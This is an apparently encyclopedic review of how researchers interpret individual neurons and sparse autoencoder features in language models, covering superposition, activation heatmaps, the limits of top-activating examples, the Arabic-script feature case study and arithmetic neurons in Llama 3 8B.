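# Activation heatmaps and direction ablation for interpreting neurons and sparse autoencoder features

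## Neurons, feature directions and sparse autoencoders

Activation heatmaps and direction ablation are methods for finding out what a small part of a language model does. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computation. The part is usually a neuron or a feature, which is a pattern that a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns to pick out of the model's internal activity. There are far too many neurons and features to study by hand, so researchers often label one by collecting the few text snippets on which it is most active and naming what the snippets have in common. A heatmap shows the activity of a neuron or feature over whole passages or a planned set of inputs. Ablation removes its contribution while the model runs, so that researchers can measure the change in the output.

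Methods developed for neurons also apply to features because the two have the same form. Each has an activation, which is a number that varies with the input, and a fixed vector that the activation multiplies. The word "unit" refers to either a neuron or a feature.

### From tokens to log-probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer in turn adds to that vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it by a linear projection and writes to it by adding a vector. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also known as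 feed-forward layers) work on each position separately.

After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the model's probabilities for the next token. The logarithm of a token's probability, called its log-probability, equals its logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token. A unit can therefore lower a token's log-probability without changing its logit, by raising the logits of other tokens.

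### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input from the residual stream. The key $k_i$ determines what neuron $i$ detects, because the dot product of $x$ and $k_i$ is large when $x$ points along $k_i$. The ReLU function replaces negative dot products with zero, and the result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its value vector $v_i$, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream. The 16-layer model in that work had 4,096 neurons in each layer, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. In at least 68% of examples, the token that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top token for any single neuron's value vector,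 so one neuron's vector is a poor guide to what its layer does.

Newer models mostly use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two reading vectors. The neuron passes the result of one through a nonlinearity and multiplies it by the result of the other. Its activation can be negative, which reverses the sign of the vector it writes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. At strong activations, the positive side responds to the sum of the two reading vectors and the negative side to their difference, up to sign conventions. The sum and difference are nearly orthogonal, and a list of the highest activations shows only the positive side.

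A neuron is one coordinate of the vector of activations inside the MLP layer. These coordinates are special because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. The coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, because one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. This difference matters in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they used activations inside the MLP layers than when they used coordinates of the layers' outputs.

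### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. In that paper, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and each feature has a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons.

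For example, two neurons can represent feature A with the direction (1, 0) and feature B with the direction (0.6, 0.8). When only B is present, at strength 5, the neurons' activations are 3 and 4. When only A is present, at strength 3, they are 3 and 0. Neuron 1 has the same activation in both cases, and only neuron 2 distinguishes them. Neuron 1's top-activating examples will therefore mix A and B, and it will look polysemantic even though each feature has a definite direction.

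Adding a third feature, C, with direction (0, 1), gives more features than neurons. The activations (3, 4) could then come from B at strength 5, or from A at strength 3 together with C at strength 4, and the activations alone can't distinguish the two cases. Sparsity makes this workable, because if each feature is rarely present, one active feature is a more likely cause than two. One of the toy networks had five features to store in two dimensions. When trained on dense features, it kept only the two most important, but when the features were 90% sparse, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Large models have much more room, because the number of almost-orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, features stored this way interfere with each other, since each active feature looks like a slight activation of its neighbours.

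Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken's group also trained models with activations so sparse that neurons usually fired alone, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained the result using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by its own token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires in only one context and about 0.7 if it fires in two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

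### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from the mixed activations. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the feature activations from an activation vector $x$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$W_e$ is the encoder matrix, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are biases, and each $d_i$ is a column of the decoder matrix with length 1. Researchers call each learned element $i$ a feature as well, in the hope that it matches something the model represents, and $d_i$ is its feature direction. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the total activation:

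$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The penalty settles the ambiguity in the two-neuron example. B alone rebuilds (3, 4) with a penalty of 5λ, whereas A and C together rebuild it equally well with a penalty of 7λ. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

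Bricken's group trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their autoencoders learned up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

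Two common variants change how the encoder selects active features. The TopK autoencoder, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), keeps only the k largest activations. The JumpReLU autoencoder, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

### How far the correspondence goes

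The autoencoder's formula has nearly the same form as the MLP layer's. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) treat the two as the same operation and run tests designed for autoencoders directly on neurons.

| | Neuron | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | nonlinearity applied to $x \cdot k_i$ | $f_i(x)$, from the encoder |
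| Vector it contributes | $v_i$, added to the residual stream | $d_i$, added to the rebuilt activations |
| Origin | part of the model | learned afterwards from the model's activations |
| Left over | nothing: neurons and bias sum exactly to the layer's output | reconstruction error |

A researcher can shade a text by the activation of a neuron or a feature, subtract its contribution, or add more of its vector. Because their autoencoders sit in different places, Templeton's feature directions lie in the residual stream, but Bricken's lie in the space of neuron activations. The MLP's output weights must convert Bricken's directions before they can be compared with a neuron's value vector.

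The differences matter most when someone edits the model. A neuron's activation is its own coordinate, and setting it to zero leaves the other neurons in the layer unchanged. An encoder computes a feature's activation from all the coordinates, and the best vector for detecting a feature is generally not the feature's direction. If an encoder used A's own direction, (1, 0), to detect A, it would give 3 when B alone was present at strength 5. Using (1, −0.75) instead gives 0 for B alone and still gives 3 for A at strength 3. The detection vector and the feature's direction also differ in real autoencoders. When Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated Bricken's work on another small model, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5.

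Biases and thresholds can also make a feature's activation differ from the vector's component along that feature's direction. If each feature's detector is its own direction, the vector (3, 4) gives 3 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. A bias of −4.5 reduces A and C to zero and B to 0.5, while a JumpReLU threshold of 4.5 sets A and C to zero and leaves B at 5. In both cases, A is inactive even though the vector has a component of 3 along A's direction.

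Feature directions are also not at right angles to each other, unlike neuron axes. A and B have a dot product of 0.6, so deleting everything along B removes part of A. In practice, a direction can involve many neurons. Bricken's group studied a feature for Arabic script whose direction had coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and no single neuron resembled it. Other learned features closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP layer's output from its input, and found that features matching one neuron made up over half of all feature activations in late layers.

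Finally, the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ only approximates $x$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines the reconstruction error as $x - \hat{x}$ and shows that it is far from random noise, since a linear function of $x$ could predict about half of it. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model's text prediction fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. An explanation based on features leaves out whatever the model does with the reconstruction error.

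### What makes a unit fire, and what its firing does

A unit needs one explanation for what activates it and another for how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fired mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model write about war. The feature probably promotes "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars, which neither observation would suggest alone.

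A ranked list of top tokens omits the context that helps make a unit fire. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scored highly. The list also omits weaker activations. Arabic script accounted for 98% of the tokens on which Bricken's Arabic feature had an activation above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. And because the list contains only text on which the unit fires, it doesn't show where the unit does not fire. The Arabic feature failed to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where another feature fired instead.

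A neuron's top-activating examples are at best weak evidence of what the neuron does when it fires. Geva and colleagues compared the token that each neuron's value vector promoted most with the token that followed the neuron's top example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and the match rate reached only 3.5% in the upper layers, which is far above chance but much too low to infer one token from the other.

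Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the same gap with written descriptions. They gave a judge model three sets of generated text, one produced by amplifying the described feature and two by amplifying random features, and asked it to choose the set that fitted the description. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on top-activating examples, against 33% for guessing. It chose correctly 56% of the time with descriptions based on the logit lens, which reads off the tokens that a direction promotes. Descriptions based on top-activating examples did better when the task was to predict which sentences would activate the feature. The ranking of the two methods also reversed between tasks for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

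## Activation heatmaps on natural text

A token heatmap shades each token according to a unit's activation on it. Unlike a list of top tokens, it shows the words around each peak and the tokens on which the unit is inactive. However, most published heatmaps come from the few passages with the highest activations, so they share many of the list's faults.

### Making a token heatmap

To make a heatmap, a researcher runs the model on a corpus, records the activation of a neuron or feature on every token, selects some passages, crops them and colours the tokens on a scale of activation. Each step affects what a reader will conclude.

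The corpus limits what the heatmaps can reveal. Neuronpedia is a public website that shows examples for individual features. Its data for one large set of autoencoders comes from 36,864 text segments of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, according to *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025). A feature that fires on one token in a million would fire about five times in that text. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, Bricken and colleagues found 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million examples, and another 168 that never fired in 100 million.

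Recording every activation takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers usually keep only a selection. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 20 million tokens, which took five days on one GPU. For each neuron, they kept counts, averages and lists of the 16 most extreme values. Each text could appear only once in a list, so one repetitive document couldn't fill it.

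A heatmap can make weak activations look strong if its colour scale is set separately for each passage. Suppose a unit's highest activation in the corpus is 10, and one passage has a single active token, with an activation of 0.5. If the scale runs from zero to the corpus maximum, that token will be almost white. If it runs from zero to the passage maximum, the token will have the darkest shade, the same as a token with an activation of 10 in another passage.

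Even a shared scale doesn't make two neurons or features comparable, because activations have no natural unit of measurement. The experiments in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) kept only activations above a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold left fewer interpretable features, but they were of better quality. Using a single threshold may also have been unfair to one of the methods compared, the crosscoder, which combines activations from several layers.

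How a passage is cropped matters because readers look for the cause of an activation in the words they can see. In most current language models, an activation depends only on its own token and the text before it, so words after the peak can't have caused it, although they may hint at what the unit helps to predict. GLUScope cuts each passage two tokens after the peak. Cropping the text before the peak is riskier because it can remove the cause.

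### From LSTM cells to feature dashboards

Activation heatmaps on text are older than the transformer. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a vector of memory cells from one character to the next. They coloured each character by tanh(c), where c is the value in one cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

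Several cells had an obvious pattern. One started each line at a high value and decayed slowly until the next newline, in effect counting line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after "if", and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell tracked quotes about 230 characters long, even though training could only detect dependencies of up to 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cells first learned shorter patterns and then generalised. A 60-character window from the middle of such a quotation would have shown one solid colour and no quotation mark.

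The LSTM heatmaps colour the text by tanh(c), where c is the cell's value. Because tanh flattens large values, cell values of 2 and 5 look nearly identical (0.96 and 1.00). The LSTM also multiplies tanh(c) by a gate between 0 and 1 before passing it on, so the colours show what a cell stores, which may differ from what the rest of the network receives. The examples show that interpretable cells exist, but they were selected for being good examples, so we can't use them to estimate how common such cells are.

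*LSTMVis* (2016) followed these static pictures with an interactive tool. Later tools covered far more units, and Gerstner and Schütze describe two of them. Neuroscope, a 2022 website, displays the top-activating texts for every neuron in a range of models. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger also shows examples with lower activations, such as those in the bottom 50%.

A typical page for an SAE feature is now a dashboard that combines heatmaps with other evidence. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 interface shows activating passages, the output tokens that the feature promotes, and how removing the feature changes each token's probability. A second view shows every feature active on each token of a single passage, which helps to show when several features each cover part of a subject.

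Many dashboards also include an automatic label. One label on Neuronpedia, for a unit that fires on "fact" and related words, was based on the top-activating tokens, the tokens after them, the top-activating texts and the output tokens that the unit promotes most. All the text in that evidence comes from the top of the activation range. Li and colleagues point out that the site also provides samples at other activation levels, but its automatic explanations for the features they used rely on the top-activating ones.

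### Why top-activating examples mislead

A unit can appear to have one clear meaning on one dataset and a different clear meaning on another. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied an earlier language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. On a set of trivia questions, the examples that most strongly activated one BERT neuron were about song lyrics. On Wikipedia, they were about historical events or began with dates, and in books, they described someone taking an object out of a container. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have seen a consistent pattern and confidently given the neuron an incomplete label.

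Superposition can produce this effect. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the first neuron activates at the full strength of feature A but at only 0.6 times the strength of feature B. If both features have a maximum strength of 10 in some corpus and never occur together, every activation above 6 comes from A. A list of the top 20 activations will probably contain only A. In a corpus without A, the same list will contain only B.

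Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the data, since common corpora cover only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space. If similar sentences lie close together in that space, the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another, so even a meaningless direction can have a coherent list of top sentences. They found the same illusion for linear combinations of neurons, which matters for SAE features because a feature direction is also a combination of neurons or of residual-stream coordinates. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

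A second problem would remain even with a perfect corpus: the highest activations may account for little of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero, one at a time, and recorded the effect on accuracy and loss for every image in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The impact $I_k(x)$ of neuron $k$ on image $x$ is the average of the two effects, each as a fraction of the model's total. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated the share of impact from the top fraction β of the dataset $D$:

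$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I_k(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, this share would equal β. The average results were as follows.

| Images with the highest activation | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
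| top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images has nearly nine times the average impact, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the total impact. One popular method for labelling neurons uses only those 15 images.

The result doesn't transfer directly to SAE features. Removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so a sparse feature's whole effect comes from the small fraction of tokens on which it fires. The top 15 tokens could account for a larger share of that effect, although they might still be a tiny part of the thousands on which a common feature fires. The measure also adds up absolute changes, so very small shifts on thousands of images can outweigh a few large ones.

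A neuron can also respond to different concepts at lower activations than at higher ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A neighbouring neuron responded to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its activations over the whole range.

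### Sampling the whole range

Bricken and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in their own earlier work: many neurons that look monosemantic in their top examples turn out to be polysemantic lower down. They now divide the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sample from each one. An annotator who didn't know which units were neurons scored 412 such intervals from 162 features and neurons. Examples from higher intervals fitted the overall interpretation better than examples from lower ones. (The comparison between neurons and features comes later.)

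Interval samples need careful interpretation because activations are usually spread very unevenly. Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens, with 9,000 in the lowest of the 11 intervals and 100 in each of the others. The 22 highest activations would all come from the highest interval, while a random sample of 22 would contain about 20 tokens from the lowest. Taking two tokens from each interval covers the whole range.

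If everything in the lowest interval is unrelated to the feature's supposed meaning and everything above it fits, then 20 of the 22 examples in the interval sample fit (91%), but only 1,000 of the 10,000 active tokens do (10%). The interval sample shows how the feature's meaning changes with activation strength, while a histogram of all activations shows how often each strength occurs. Bricken's group combined the two by colouring each bar of the histogram according to how much of it came from the supposed context.

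A third method weights each token by its activation. If the intervals in the example are one unit wide, the 9,000 weak tokens average about 0.5 and contribute 4,500 to the total activation. The other 1,000 average about 6 and contribute 6,000. By this measure, the interpretation covers 57% of the feature's activity.

Weighting by activation makes sense if stronger activations have larger effects on the output. In the one-layer model that Bricken's group studied, a feature's contribution to the logits is proportional to its activation, apart from a normalisation step. The group believed that stronger activations generally have larger effects in deeper models too, but acknowledged that they had no conclusive argument for this.

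### Four sign combinations in gated neurons

Gated neurons, which combine two readings of the residual stream, need a further division of the data. In the common version known as SwiGLU, the activation is

$$\mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Swish is close to $x$ for large positive inputs and slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28. The activation is therefore positive whenever the two readings have the same sign, but when both are negative it stays small unless $x_{\text{in}}$ is very negative. Ranking examples by activation will mix the two cases, and those with both readings positive will usually fill the top.

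GLUScope separates all four sign combinations and shows how often each occurs, along with its top examples. Gerstner and Schütze demonstrate it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo whose output vector closely matches the token "again". The neuron's two reading vectors both point away from "again" and are very similar to each other, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the two readings to share a sign and the activation to be mostly positive. But 67.7% of its activations had a positive gate and a negative second reading, which makes the product negative. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later".

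The top positive examples had no obvious theme. The strongest was on the word "door", and the next was on the end of "volcanoes". The interpretable cases were the 17.3% in which both readings were negative. In these, "again" was often the correct next token, or at least a plausible one, as after "once". Their activations never exceeded 1.58, and the neuron's full range was −5.12 to 3.48, so an ordinary list of extreme values would have missed them.

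This example covers only one neuron, chosen to demonstrate the tool, and two of its four combinations remained unexplained. SAE features with a ReLU encoder don't have this problem because their activations can't be negative and each comes from a single reading.

### The Arabic-script feature

Once a researcher has a candidate meaning for a unit, they can measure its specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the fraction of the unit's active tokens on which the supposed context is present. Sensitivity is the fraction of tokens in that context on which the unit is active. In medical statistics, specificity instead means the fraction of negative cases that a test correctly excludes, which is far too lenient a measure for rare contexts. If a context covers 0.13% of tokens, a unit that fires on all of it and on 1% of everything else would have 99% specificity by the medical definition, but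 only about 12% of its active tokens would be in the context.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, and their Arabic feature provides the fullest published example of these measurements. Arabic letters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a program can score text without a human judge. The score estimates how much more likely a string $s$ is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole:

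$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

By this score, 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active were Arabic script, about 620 times the rate in the data overall. The share was 25% for the weakest activations and 98% for those above 5. In the plot weighted by activation, most of the total came from Arabic script.

Sensitivity was lower. The main feature missed the "al-" prefixes, which a second Arabic feature covered. The tokeniser also often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the main feature typically fired only on the second, while a third feature fired on the first. A heatmap of the main feature alone would show these gaps but not their causes.

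For a single number that reflects both specificity and sensitivity, the researchers calculated the correlation between the feature's activation and the script score over 40 million tokens, counting negative scores as zero. It was 0.74. They repeated the analysis for three other features, and the reasons for the lower correlations are instructive. (Base64 is a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols.)

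| Feature | Correlation with its score | Why they disagree | Neuron with the most similar activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | the score misses sequences with spaces or punctuation | DNA is a tiny part of what activates it |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | other features cover some of the tokens | responds to many non-English languages |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | another feature fires on the first part of split characters | the same neuron as for Arabic |
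| Base64 | 0.38 | the score includes hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature | also responds to code, HTML and parts of web addresses |

A low correlation can come from a poor score or a poor feature. The DNA feature fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence began. This counts as an error under the score, but removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed.

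The researchers also checked that the autoencoder hadn't just rediscovered an Arabic neuron. They searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic script and found it in only one neuron, in a single example. Eighteen of that neuron's other examples were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's fired on a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Superposition would predict this, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once, so languages can share a neuron with little confusion. A researcher who examined only neurons would probably never have discovered that the model represents Arabic script separately. In a second model, trained from a different random seed, an autoencoder found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature.

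This evidence shows what activates the feature. To test its effect, the researchers ran the model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the feature's contribution throughout a passage, and ran the rest of the model. This made Arabic tokens less likely, especially where the feature had been more active. The only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The dashboards show these changes as coloured underlines beneath the activation shading, so readers can compare the feature's activation with its effect on the same passage.

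They also tested the opposite intervention by fixing the feature at its highest observed activation. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, it wrote Arabic script instead of continuing the sequence as it normally would. The autoencoder never saw the model's outputs during training, so training couldn't have built in this agreement between the feature's activations and its effects.

Bricken's group chose the four features because a program can recognise their contexts, so they were not a random sample. The group pointed out that a similar score would be hard to write for text about fantasy games, for example. The model had a single layer.

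### What weak activations may mean

Even where the Arabic feature was barely active, a quarter of the tokens were Arabic script, about 190 times the base rate. Bricken and colleagues offered three explanations for the other three quarters. The score may be wrong, because spaces, newlines and punctuation within Arabic text fall outside the Arabic blocks of Unicode. A weak activation may represent a low but reasonable confidence that the text is Arabic. Or the autoencoder may have too few features, so that properties with no feature of their own appear as weak activations of others.

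A fourth possibility is that the feature's direction is slightly wrong. If a detector has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the direction of an unrelated property, that property will produce an activation of 1 whenever it is present at strength 10, unless the encoder's bias removes it. The highest activations will still come mostly from the true context. This would explain why the lower intervals fit worse, but a heatmap alone can't distinguish an error in the direction from the model's uncertainty.

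Some features keep their meaning better than others as activation falls. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) divided features into five groups by their accuracy on an interpretability test. The best group remained accurate from the highest activations to the lowest, while accuracy dropped more sharply in the other groups. A clean set of top examples therefore does not show whether a feature is also clean at lower activations.

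One response is to eliminate weak activations. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders whose features could only be 0 or 1. The features became considerably more interpretable, but reconstruction error rose, which suggests that the graded values carried information about the model's activations. The binary autoencoders also learned more features that fired extremely often and had no clear meaning. After Quirke and colleagues adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features fired, ordinary autoencoders scored slightly higher than binary ones. Making activations binary may therefore just move the uninterpretable part elsewhere.

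### What observation leaves open

Heatmaps of active passages are a poor test of sensitivity because they leave out passages where the unit should have fired but didn't. The Arabic feature was unusual because it had a score that could find such passages. For other features, a researcher can generate new text that ought to activate the feature and check whether it does. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) applied this test and found eight features with automated interpretability scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. For three of the eight, the test may be at fault, since the generated passages began with the text meant to activate the feature. The paper also found features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores, and these usually looked interpretable on inspection.

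Coherent examples can also reflect the data more than the model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of their model's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and would have looked clean in a heatmap. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. The trained model's features were richer by comparison, but a clean heatmap for a single word is weak evidence that the model learned anything.

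*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, raises a more basic objection to judging features by the text that activates them. It argues that this practice assumes each feature has one meaning. Even if a model represents properties as directions, and fits more of them into a layer than the layer has neurons, some directions may not have a meaning that a person could read from examples. On this view, a feature with a confusing heatmap may still be part of how the model works, and the percentage of features with clear heatmaps is a questionable measure of an autoencoder's success.

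Properties that occur together in ordinary text are hard to separate by observation. Arabic script usually comes with the Arabic language, so a feature for either would have similar top examples. Bricken's feature also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, and this suggests that it responds to the script rather than the language. Testing it on Arabic written in Latin letters and English written in Arabic letters would give stronger evidence, but researchers may have to write those examples themselves because few corpora contain many of them.

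## Activation heatmaps over designed inputs: the arithmetic neurons

An input-grid heatmap shows how a unit's activation varies with two input variables, each of which can have many values. A researcher runs the model on every combination of the variables' values and plots the unit's activation in a grid with one cell per combination. For example, four texts, one for each combination of two languages and two scripts, would be enough to separate a feature for Arabic script from a feature for the Arabic language. With scripts as rows and languages as columns, the script feature would fill one row and the language feature would fill one column. The best-studied grids come from arithmetic, where a program can write every input and calculate every correct answer.

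### Reading the shapes

In the grids described here, the first number in the problem runs up the vertical axis and the second runs along the horizontal axis.

| Shape | What the unit responds to |
|---|---|
| One horizontal band | first number within a range |
| One vertical band | second number within a range |
| Evenly spaced horizontal lines | first number with a fixed remainder, such as all numbers ending in 6 |
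| Diagonal band falling to the right | a sum within a range |
| Diagonal band rising to the right | a difference within a range |
| Evenly spaced diagonals | a sum or difference with a fixed remainder |
| Regular grid of dots | a fixed remainder for each number |
| Single patch | both numbers within ranges |

A list of top-activating examples often can't show which rule a neuron follows. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to "226 - 68", "231 - 70" and "240 - 75". It could be detecting a first number between 220 and 240, or a result of about 160. In a grid, the first rule would produce a horizontal band and the second a diagonal one. The cell for "226 - 10" would be active only under the first rule.

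### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these grids to work out how Llama 3 8B and three other models answer prompts such as "226 - 68 =". Llama 3 8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one step. The researchers recorded activations at the equals sign, because attention heads copy both numbers and the operator to that position. From layer 16 onwards, a linear classifier could recover the correct answer from these activations.

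The researchers first reduced the number of neurons to study. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the model's probabilities shifted from the original answer to the other prompt's answer. Few neurons had a large effect. The model could still answer correctly when the researchers kept only the top 200 neurons in each later layer (about 1.5%) and fixed the rest at their average activations. The top neurons differed by operation, but on average, 54% of the neurons in two operations' combined sets belonged to both.

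Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the activations of these neurons for operands from 0 to 300. One neuron in layer 24 fired for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, which form a diagonal band on the heatmap that includes "226 - 68 =". It also slightly raised the logits of the numbers in that range. These include the correct answer, 158, but also 30 other numbers, so the model needs more neurons to narrow the answer down. For example, one might respond to an even first number and another to results ending in 8. The researchers called this combination of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

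Some neurons had a direct link between what activated them and what they promoted. One in layer 30 fired when the two numbers in a subtraction were equal and promoted "0". Neurons that responded to the size or remainder of a single number often promoted no relevant answers and probably supply information to later layers.

### Matching neurons to rules

To label thousands of neurons, the researchers automated the comparison between heatmaps and rules. For the layer-24 neuron and the rule "result between 150 and 180", the procedure has seven steps:

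1. Plot the neuron's activation for every subtraction.
2. Apply the logit lens to the neuron's output vector to score every number token.
3. Make a second grid, in which each cell contains the score of that problem's correct answer.
4. Multiply the two grids cell by cell, which gives the neuron's direct contribution to each correct answer.
5. Take the cells with the highest values, as many as there are problems that fit the rule.
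6. List the problems that fit the rule.
7. Calculate what fraction of the two lists is the same, and give the neuron the label if the fraction is at least 0.6.

Rules about only one of the numbers skip steps 2 to 4, since such neurons may not promote answers directly.

The 60% threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. With numbers from 0 to 300, 45,451 subtractions have a result of zero or more, and 4,216 of those results lie between 150 and 180. To pass for this range, at least 2,530 of the neuron's top 4,216 problems must fit the rule. Only 9% of a random selection would fit, so an overlap of 60% is strong evidence. But about half of all the subtractions have an even first number, so a random selection would score 50% on that rule, and a neuron with only a weak tendency to activate more on even first numbers could pass.

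The procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. This figure depends on the list of candidate rules, which the researchers compiled by looking at heatmaps. It also depends on the threshold, which they chose by estimating the number of false matches by hand.

### Knocking out the neurons

To test whether the model needs these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues set these neurons' activations to zero. In one experiment, they knocked out all the neurons with a given label and compared the model's accuracy on 100 problems that fitted the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and by less on the others.

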